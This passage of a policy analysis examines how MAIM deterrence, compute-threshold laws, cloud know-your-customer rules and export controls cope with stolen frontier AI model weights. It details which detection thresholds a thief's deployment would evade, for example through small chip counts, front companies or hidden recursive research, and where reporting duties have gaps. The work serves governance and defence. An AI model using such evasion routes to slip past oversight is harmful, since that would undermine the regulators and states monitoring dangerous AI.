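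Whether a thief satisfies the first condition depends on which action MAIM is meant to prevent. If it is a bid for superintelligence through automated research, the thief has to start a recursion like anyone else, and so has to cross the red line. But the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. A state that steals a model with those capabilities has them as soon as it gets the model running, without doing any research or crossing the red line. A thief might even steal a finished superintelligence, which would also require no recursion, though the thief wouldn't have a monopoly because the owner would have the superintelligence too.

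The second condition is harder still to meet. Somebody might detect either the theft or the use of the stolen model. The best place to detect the theft is the owner's network, where unusual access to the weights may leave a record. A company that discovers the theft quickly can tell its government when to start looking, which a satellite cannot do. A third country has no such record, so if Russia stole an American model, China might hear of it only if the Americans chose to say so. A state can reliably detect the use of the model only if the thief runs it on a large scale, in a new building, or within reach of a well-placed informant.

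Abecassis also thinks MAIM's plan for improving its monitoring is circular. States would obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but the threat is convincing only if they can tell when a rival has crossed the line, which requires the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid this by starting with the spying and sabotage that states can already do and adding verification as relations allow. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the generals haven't defined how destructive an attack would have to be.

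This is a fair answer to the complaint that the line is vague. It doesn't help with a thief, though, because the example is a power grid failure, which millions of people notice within seconds. A government can leave its limit unclear if it is sure to notice when someone goes far beyond it, but it can't be sure of noticing a hidden recursion.

The sixth condition relates to a critique from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state gains little by giving in to a MAIM threat. It would lose its programme by stopping or through sabotage, so it may as well carry on in the hope of keeping it. They also call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reject that description, arguing that the bid for total dominance is coercive and the sabotage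 is self-defence. They answer the main argument by saying that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, would learn which methods its rivals consider most dangerous, and would reveal its intentions by continuing.

Much of this reply fails against a thief, who gets the model without the training that may have taken its owner hundreds of millions of chip-hours. If rivals destroy the chips the thief is using, it can start again elsewhere with the same model. A few extra drives are enough to protect the weights from sabotage. Rivals also can't learn anyone's intentions from a secret programme until somebody finds it. The threat would have to include something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis considers such punishment much more likely to escalate than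 an attack that only makes the project fail.

Punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney list attribution among seven respects in which MAIM compares badly with MAD, along with the clarity of the red line, the visibility of an attack, the survival and success of retaliation, the risk of losing control of the weapon and the lack of a shared understanding. Hendrycks and Khoja consider most such comparisons unhelpful. They point out that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on identifying the saboteur, because a state will be wary of sabotage even if it can't tell who would do it. That is correct, but a theft creates a different attribution problem. If an American company finds that somebody has copied its weights, Washington must establish who has them before it can sabotage anything, and the intruder may have posed as someone else.

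### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would move the red line from recursion to the fabrication of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which happen earlier and are easier to monitor. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits, because the aim is to prevent advanced development altogether.

A red line at chip fabrication would limit how far a thief could expand its computing capacity, but it would not reveal the theft or affect chips that already exist. A state with 5,000 chips and no prospect of getting more could use a stolen model for espionage or weapons research, but would struggle to run enough experiments to overtake anyone.

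A limit on concentration would work in a similar way. A limit low enough to prevent frontier training would also hinder the large experiments that a recursion eventually needs, and states would have to dismantle or divide the big data centres where a thief could otherwise hide those experiments. The first agents, running on 250 or 2,500 chips, would probably fall below the limit. A limit low enough to cover them would also cover hospitals, universities and small companies, and would give inspectors far more sites to check.

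The main strength of the earlier lines is that if they prevent anyone from building a model capable of autonomous research, there is no such model to steal. This makes them a much better safeguard against theft than MAIM's own line, which allows the model to be built and is then meant to control its use. But states must agree on the earlier lines, or enforce them, before the model exists, because after that its weights can survive any restriction on building another.

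Hendrycks and Khoja are open to drawing lines earlier. They say that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, the transparency that MAIM encourages could help states commit to limits with a wider margin. They expect states to begin with threats and work towards such limits, whereas Abecassis doubts that the threats will hold long enough for that to happen.

### Spying to watch and spying to steal

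Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on what states would have to see. Hendrycks, who edits the magazine, replied there with Khoja a month later.

Arnold identifies four problems. States may watch the wrong things, since watching chips, compute and data centres reveals little about new algorithms. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose low cost and high quality surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Development may be spread over more laboratories and sites than they can cover. And spying may provoke the other side, partly because monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing the secrets needed to develop the technology first.

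Theft makes each of these problems worse. A state can gain capability in the time it takes to copy some files, and observers couldn't predict the jump by counting its chips. They would also have more places to watch, because a state with no notable AI laboratory could acquire a frontier model overnight. Arnold worries about both attacking a harmless project and missing a dangerous one. He imagines Washington mistaking a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. If China had a stolen model, the cloud service could be real and still have a recursion running in one part of it, so correctly identifying the building's purpose wouldn't rule out a dangerous project.

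The overlap between watching and stealing is peculiar to AI. During the Cold War the superpowers came to tolerate each other's spy satellites, which could photograph missile silos but could not take the missiles. A spy who gets inside an AI laboratory to find out how good its latest model is may be a few steps from stealing it. A company that discovers the intruder has to assume that the intruder came to steal the model. If it responds by shutting everyone out, its rivals lose sight of the project and may conclude that it is preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja list avoiding drastic hardening against sabotage among MAIM's stabilising measures, which suggests that they see this danger too.

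The two kinds of spying can be separated to some extent. A rival that wants reassurance needs to know how capable the models are, how many chips the company is using and whether people still direct the research, but it doesn't need the weights. A laboratory could guard the weights closely and the rest less strictly, or its government could offer the information openly through the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja want. Inspections would be considerably better than spying, but both sides would have to agree to them, and neither could be certain that the other's disclosures were complete, because a state could be truthful about its own training while secretly using a stolen model.

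Arnold expects Chinese intelligence to have an easier time monitoring American AI development than the reverse, because American laboratories have poor security and work in an open society, whereas the leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with strong counterintelligence. If so, the United States would be more likely to have a model stolen and less able to find out what happened to it. Chinese firms have published many of their models openly, which helps American analysts follow their progress, but an intelligence service would be unlikely to publish a model it had stolen.

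Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden advances would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, so Arnold's objection is not an argument for doing nothing. But their reply doesn't show that the deterrence would work. A scheme that depends on noticing a project in time is weaker against projects that nobody notices, even if every alternative has the same problem.

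### Depending less on what rivals can see

The debate continued into 2026. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call MAIM a prominent example of arms control for military AI. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still referred readers to Hendrycks and his critics for opposing views. Two of the three critics at RAND have meanwhile worked on alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want to make the American AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, so that a rival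 has less to gain from attacking them and the United States has less reason to panic.

Resilience deals with theft better than sabotage does, though neither proposal is mainly about theft. A country that can withstand an AI-assisted cyberattack is protected whether the attacker trained its model or stole it, and its government doesn't have to find the attacker's data centre beforehand. How much protection resilience can offer depends on Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's opening claim. If a short lead in superintelligence would overwhelm any defence, a state can't safely wait to see what its rival does, and must again look for a project that may be too small to find.

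## Laws triggered by training compute

A government can order companies at home to report their training runs, whereas it would have to spy on a rival country to learn about runs there. Several laws require such reports and use training compute to decide which companies must make them. Each law covers models trained with more than a set number of operations. It also defines who must carry out the duties, and this definition matters more than the compute threshold when a model is stolen.

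### The thresholds in December 2026

President Biden's order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, was the first American measure triggered by training compute. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and left the Secretary of Commerce to choose a better one.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has the capabilities that put it in the strictest class, models "with systemic risk", though the provider may argue otherwise. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the European threshold but fall well short of the American one. The duties on providers began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce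 them a year later.

Three American states have since passed laws that again use the 10²⁶ threshold. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes as the result of negotiations with lawmakers. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Springfield Business Journal reports that Governor JB Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress had been unwilling to pass anything similar. All three laws put heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by compute and switched to revenue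 in the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Law | Training compute | Who owes the duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ | Companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a model | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and "places it on the market" | In force |
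| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | A person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | The same words as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a model | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The state laws may not last in their current form. The president ordered federal agencies to consider withholding some grants from states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

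None of the five texts covers a person merely for having the weights. Executive Order 14110 came closest, because it required developers to report "on an ongoing basis" who owned and possessed their models' weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. A company that knew an intruder had copied its weights could hardly have given a complete account of who possessed them without mentioning the theft, but only the developer had to report. The order applied a possession rule only to hardware. Anyone who came to "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster had to declare its location and total power. The provisional threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A thief running 30,000 agents on 1,500 chips would have been far below it.

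### Three holders of the same stolen model

Suppose a Californian company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to meet the compute threshold in all five texts, and somebody copies the weights. The legal requirements that follow depend on who ends up with the copy.

None of these laws imposes a duty on a foreign state that runs a stolen model at home for its intelligence service, because the state did not train or develop the model. The New York and Illinois laws also define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a foreign spy agency would fall outside them even if it had trained the model itself. The AI Act applies to providers in other countries only when they bring a model to the EU market, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The thief's staff, and perhaps the victim, would know about the copy, but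 no regulator would receive a document about it.

If a supplier renames the stolen model and sells access to a company that doesn't know its origin, neither has any duties under the American texts, because neither trained the model. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so the model could fall within the law's scope even though nobody selling or using it has any duties.

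In Europe, the buyer would have any duties that apply to its use of an AI system, while the model's provider would have the duties concerning the model itself. The supplier has placed the model on the market, but it is doubtful whether it "develops" a model that it stole. The Commission would presumably argue that a firm selling a model as its own is its provider, and a court might well agree, since otherwise a firm could avoid the Act by stealing a model. The supplier would then have to notify the Commission, document how the model was trained and with how much compute, and publish a summary of the training data, so it would need to invent a training history. The Commission's AI Office could ask questions about that history and compare it with the chips the supplier is known to own, so it has a better chance of noticing something wrong than American regulators do. If the supplier filed nothing,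 however, the Office could examine only the model's public behaviour.

The hardest case is a domestic group that steals the weights and fine-tunes them. Executive Order 14110 might have covered the group if it was a company and fine-tuning counted as "developing", because the order's compute condition applied to how the model was trained, regardless of who trained it. California's statute is narrower. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A group that used only a few thousand chip-hours for fine-tuning would fall short of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

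Someone could argue that a person who fine-tunes a stolen model has trained a frontier model with more than 10²⁶ operations, most of them the victim's, because California's law defines a frontier model by counting the compute of "the original training run" together with any later fine-tuning by a developer. The argument is stronger in Illinois, whose *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the words about what the person has used. Even there it seems unlikely to succeed, because it would also turn every small business that adapts a large open-weight model into a frontier developer, and California's legislature expressly wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also interprets the law as regulating those who trained the model.

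One clause in the New York text seems to go further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes a penalty of $1,000 a day on "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement, and a thief who runs a stolen model is operating one. But the penalty is for lacking a statement that the same section requires only of large frontier developers. The act also doesn't define "large frontier model". If a court read the clause broadly, the group would owe less per day than the rent on a modest cluster.

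The AI Act does not cover the same group unless it does a great deal of further training. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model imagined here, a third is 10²⁶ operations, as much as a whole frontier run. A modifier who can't find out the original figure uses a third of the 10²⁵ threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. At Sastry and colleagues' rate for an H100, 1,500 chips would take 12 weeks to perform that many operations. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. And if the group never offers the model to anyone, it has not placed the model on the market at all.

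Few people could expose the group. A cloud company that rents it chips might do so, if the company had a duty to ask questions. An employee might also do so, but the whistleblower rules in the Illinois bill, at least in the version the Illinois General Assembly had shortly before enactment, protect employees of a frontier developer. The group is probably not a frontier developer, so its staff would have to rely on more general laws.

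### A thief abroad and a thief at home

The foreign state and the domestic group both escape the law, but for different reasons that need different remedies. California could cover the domestic group by extending its definition to anyone who holds a frontier model's weights. That change would not stop a foreign intelligence service, which already ignored the law against breaking into the company's computers. Only pressure from other countries, or an agreement with the country concerned, could change what it does.

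The police can reach the domestic group, and the theft is a crime regardless of the AI statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Trump's 2026 AI order directs the Justice Department to give priority to AI-assisted cybercrime under existing criminal law. But the definitions leave the group with no duty to disclose the model, assess its risks or keep it secure after obtaining it. A legislature could add such a duty by borrowing the language that Executive Order 14110 used for computing clusters.

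Thieves would not obey a duty to register, so the change would matter more for honest people who come into contact with the model, such as a hosting company or a buyer who begins to suspect where it came from. They can currently stay silent without breaking any of the three state laws. A rule on possession would have to exempt models that their developers publish openly, or it would cover everyone who downloads a sufficiently large one. It could exempt them by applying only to weights that the holder knows, or has good reason to suspect, were taken without permission.

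Under an earlier draft of the RAISE Act, printed by the New York State Senate, a developer that transferred its full intellectual property rights in a model would also have passed its legal duties to the recipient. A thief acquires no such rights, so the clause would not have passed those duties to someone who stole the model.

### What the victim has to do

The laws are more useful before a theft, while a company they cover still holds the weights. Large developers in California must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York and Illinois use the same wording. None of the three states sets a minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by following a framework that requires little. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check compliance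 every year from 2028. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only against large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model does not have to have a security framework.

All three state laws also require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the best model in California and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require its developer to tell the state.

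The other kinds of incident would rarely cover a theft of weights. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. But a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a state's hackers directed using the stolen model probably wouldn't qualify. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death, but a theft of weights doesn't become a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt.

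Once the condition is met, developers ordinarily have 72 hours to report in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The period starts when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, has reasonable grounds to believe it has occurred. A company that knows its weights were stolen may still not know that an injury on another continent involved them.

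The earlier New York draft did not include the injury condition. It listed the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A company would have had 72 hours to report such a theft. New York might still restore some of this by regulation, because the final act lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements.

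The European rules are stronger on this point, though partly through voluntary commitments. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and its preamble mentions theft. Providers must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they cause. Under the more detailed code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. An American company may therefore have to report a theft to the EU that it does not have to report to California.

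Other countries would learn little from the reports that the American states receive, because all three states exempt the reports from public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries. This confidentiality is sensible while an investigation is under way.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim, who also worked on Sastry and colleagues' paper, and Leonie Koessler accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that regulators should use it as an initial filter. Compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help check it. Models over the threshold would then get closer scrutiny, including tests of what they can do, and the test results would determine which precautions are necessary. The filter would spare thousands of smaller developers and identify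 the few companies regulators should talk to.

Heim and Koessler wanted a way to identify developers of potentially dangerous models, and theft is not much of an objection to a compute threshold used for that purpose. The threshold identifies a developer whose model is later stolen in plenty of time to demand better security. It also classifies the stolen copy correctly, since a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations remains a frontier model under the state laws wherever the file goes. The copy drops out of regulation at the next step, because the laws apply to whoever trained the model and the thief did not train it.

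The defence is weaker on what should happen after the filter. If the closer scrutiny also applies only to the developer, anyone who later holds the model is never subject to it. Training compute is also harder to verify once a model has been copied. A regulator can compare a developer's declared compute with its chip-hours and electricity bills, but a file of weights contains no reliable record of the operations that produced it, and a thief can claim to have trained the model with little compute. Models trained below a threshold are a separate problem, because the threshold itself misses them.

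Replacing the compute threshold with a capability test would solve only part of this problem. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes Trump's 2026 order, which calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A stolen copy would score as well as the original, so a thief couldn't disguise it by lying about how it was trained. But the scheme is voluntary and a thief is unlikely to take part, so someone would still have to find the stolen copy before it could be tested.

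## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

A thief who lacks the chips to run a stolen model can rent them from a cloud company, which might have a duty to find out who its customer is. Banks have such know-your-customer duties to combat money laundering. The US Commerce Department proposed similar ones for cloud computing in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls.

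### Whom a provider would identify

The proposed rule covers American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning remote computers that customers rent to run their own software. BIS estimated that it would affect about 25 companies, or at most 1,812 if resellers are included.

A provider would first ask each new customer for enough information to determine whether the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the country. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rule would require nothing further.

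The provider would collect a foreign customer or owner's name, address, contact details, source of payment and the internet addresses that the customer connects from. It would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account and keep the records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to make the same checks, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers would be exempt.

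### Which training runs a provider would report

A provider would also have to report to the department when it knows or has reason to believe that a transaction by or for a foreign person "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The rule defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. It doesn't say how large the model must be. Commerce would publish technical conditions later, which might include a threshold for training compute.

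The provider would have 15 days to report who the customer is, roughly how many operations the run will take, when it will start and finish, and what chips it will use. The report would also describe how the trained weights will be protected and list any unauthorised access to model weights or source code in the previous four years. The last item seems to ask about thefts the customer has suffered, so a customer that had stolen a model could answer truthfully without mentioning that model.

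The 2024 proposal appears never to have become law, so American cloud companies very probably had no duties under it in December 2026. The training reports rested on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, although the identity checks have a separate basis in an order of January 2021. A tracker's copy of the Federal Register entry from February 2026 shows no final rule, which is weak evidence by itself. But IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that in June two members of Congress introduced a bill to let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. They would have had less reason to do so if reporting were already compulsory.

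### A customer with a stolen model

Suppose the rule were in force, and a foreign company rented 50 H100s to run a stolen model for a cyber unit. The provider would check the company's identity as usual, then consider whether the transaction could result in the training of a large model. It would have nothing to report, because the model is already trained and the customer only wants to run it. This would be so even if the provider knew that the model was one of the most capable in the world.

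In one place, the rule's explanatory text mentions a duty to report transactions that might result in a customer "obtaining or using" a large model, which would cover a thief. But the section that creates the duty mentions only training, and a provider could safely follow that section.

Fine-tuning could change the result. It counts as training under the rule because the model learns from data. If Commerce's technical conditions described the finished model rather than the compute used on the rented chips, a provider would have to report a foreign customer it knew was fine-tuning a stolen frontier model, even for only a few thousand chip-hours. The state laws on frontier developers probably wouldn't cover that customer. The provider would still need some reason to believe the model was large, and it wouldn't have to report a customer who used the model unchanged.

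The identity checks would be more useful than the training reports. A provider might wonder why a new trading company with no AI products needs hundreds of chips. The records could also help after a theft is discovered. If investigators traced the break-in to a payment account or internet address, they could look for the same details among cloud customers, and the two-year retention period would give them time to do it. If the cyber unit launched attacks from the rented machines, the provider might detect them. Commerce could then restrict the accounts of foreign customers with a pattern of such attacks.

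An intelligence service can prepare for these checks by using a front company with plausible owners. Some commenters on an earlier version of the plan told BIS that malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity verification. A domestic group would have an easier time, because the provider's duties end once it establishes that the customer and its owners are US persons.

### What the machines reveal

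*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers already record besides the name on the account: the number and type of chips, how long the customer uses them, the traffic between servers and to the outside, and the electricity consumed. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers do not collect the customer's code or data, which would violate the customer's privacy.

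These measurements can help to distinguish training from inference, but a stolen model looks much like a lawful one.

| What the provider sees | Large training run | Stolen model in use | Lawful model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tens of thousands | A few dozen to many thousands | A few dozen to many thousands |
| Duration | Weeks or months | As long as the customer wants | As long as the customer wants |
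| Traffic between servers | Heavy throughout | Light between separate copies | Light between separate copies |
| Traffic to the outside | Little | Requests and answers | Requests and answers |
| Payment | Very large | Depends on scale | Depends on scale |

The customer must also upload the weights to the rented machines, so the provider might see a transfer of about a terabyte. But companies upload large open-weight models for ordinary reasons, so the size of the upload doesn't show whether the weights were stolen.

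Seferis and Fist propose a deliberately cautious test to catch developers who divide a training run among several accounts or providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. A provider would compare each customer's total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers with three thresholds. A workload above all three counts as training, and a workload above only one or two counts as "potentially training". For total operations they suggest 10²⁴, a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, so that the test also catches the parts of a divided run. Providers would then add up the parts and pass suspicious cases on for inspection.

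They conclude that detection is probably feasible, since a developer can add misleading activity to a training run but can't remove the computation the run needs. They haven't tested the method on real workloads, and their argument assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and that these companies would share information about large customers.

Running a stolen model could trigger the same test. A thief running 30,000 research agents on 1,500 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about eight days at the chips' peak speed, so the provider would soon flag the account. The cyber unit's 50 chips would take nearly eight months, and a weapons team's 16 chips about two years, unless one of the other two thresholds caught them earlier. But the flag only means that the customer may be training a model. An inspector would find that the customer was not training one, and would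 close the case unless they also asked where the model came from.

To recognise a training run that several accounts are carrying out at the same time, providers would look for large amounts of data passing between the accounts. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently. It works even less well for inference, because copies of a finished model already run independently of one another.

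### Rules based on access

Later American measures have paid more attention to who gets to use the chips, though guidance that Commerce issued in May 2025 still concerned training. Commerce warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips or cloud services if it knew that they would help train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another arms-embargoed country. In the same period, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them freely in neighbouring countries.

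Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a BIS rule has restricted chips in data centres that give companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Above it, the supplier of the chips needs a licence, and so does a foreign data centre that later starts to provide such access. Suppliers must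 also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers.

This rule applies whether the customer is training a model or running one. A Chinese company that rented 1,500 H100s in Malaysia to run a stolen model would be over the limit, and the data centre couldn't lawfully serve it without a licence. The cyber unit's 50 chips would be far below the limit, as would the 500 it would need for a model ten times larger. Whether a licence is needed also depends on who owns the customer, so a well-disguised front company could avoid the requirement.

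The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to an item if its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Running a stolen model could meet that test as easily as training a new one. But the bill only gives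 Commerce the power to write rules, and those rules might again apply only to large customers. As of 17 November, the Senate had not passed the bill (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Under the Cloud Security Act, a voluntary reporting bill of June 2026, a provider that suspected a customer of running a stolen model could tell the Commerce Department without having to decide whether the customer was training anything. This would help only if the provider became suspicious.

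### Whether to extend reporting to inference

Large deployments use many chips even when nobody is training a model, which is the best reason to report them. A rule could require providers to report any foreign customer above a certain number of chip-hours, and to ask which model the customer runs and how it obtained it. A customer with an open-weight model could name it, and one with a licensed model could produce the licence. A customer who claimed to have trained a frontier model itself would have to say where, and on whose chips. A thief could lie, but investigators would then have a specific claim to check, especially if a developer had just reported a theft.

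Checking what customers say they are running would be harder. Customers pay providers to keep their weights private, so banks and hospitals might reasonably object to having them inspected. Commenters on the earlier plan also raised European and Californian privacy law. Technical methods of verifying a declared workload might avoid some of this intrusion, but providers don't yet use them for this purpose.

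Most of the commenters also expected the identity checks alone to be a burden, and some warned that foreign customers would move to other countries' providers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim of the 2024 proposal in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that its deficiencies would make it ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, favoured the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until allies had agreed to matching rules. Their advice applies more strongly to inference, because a customer who needs only 50 chips can choose from many providers, while few companies anywhere can rent out 100,000 for a training run.

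The volume of lawful use is probably the most serious obstacle. Seferis and Fist can tolerate false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training, but thousands of companies routinely run inference. A threshold of several hundred chips would spare most of them but also miss the cyber unit and the weapons team. Reporting therefore seems worthwhile for large foreign rentals, where it might expose a research programme or a public service built on a stolen model. For smaller rentals, a regulator would receive many reports about ordinary businesses and have little means of identifying the thief.

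Know-your-customer rules don't affect a state that runs the model in its own data centres, as China could at Horinger. Even a state with far fewer chips would hesitate to put a stolen model on a foreign company's machines, because that company's government might find it. The rules are more likely to catch criminal groups, and poorer states that want to use a model on a scale their own chips can't support.

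## Weight security as a condition of compute-based governance

The remote-access rule restricts who may use American chips but doesn't cover the models that run on them. An earlier American rule tried to control both. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also introduced what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the first export controls on AI model weights.

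### The weight control

The control applied to models with unpublished weights whose training, including any fine-tuning, took 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because people around the world already had copies of models trained with less compute and could get them from foreign suppliers.

Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence. BIS would normally have granted one for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refused one for anywhere else. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology, because developers could otherwise have avoided it by training abroad.

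Open-weight models were exempt, as were versions fine-tuned with a fairly small amount of compute. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of publication to small firms and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The effective threshold would therefore have risen each time a developer published a stronger model.

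AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the conditions under which companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries could store controlled weights in most other countries without a licence. The data centre had to meet the standards for the American government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. It needed guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and its server rooms could not have windows. The weights had to be on machines that held no other organisation's data.

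The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection with access to the weights. If the limit was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could allow only narrow, defined uses of that connection, such as sending the model questions. At about 63 kilobytes a second, someone could extract a one-terabyte model in six months. A few hundred agents writing ordinary text would produce that much data, so any sizeable public service would have had to restrict its connections to such uses.

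These measures would have made theft harder at foreign sites, but export controls don't apply to weights kept in the United States, where an intelligence service could still try to steal them. Thieves would also ignore the licence requirement. The weight control could reduce theft only indirectly, by limiting the number of places that held the weights and improving security at some of them.

### Withdrawal and replacement

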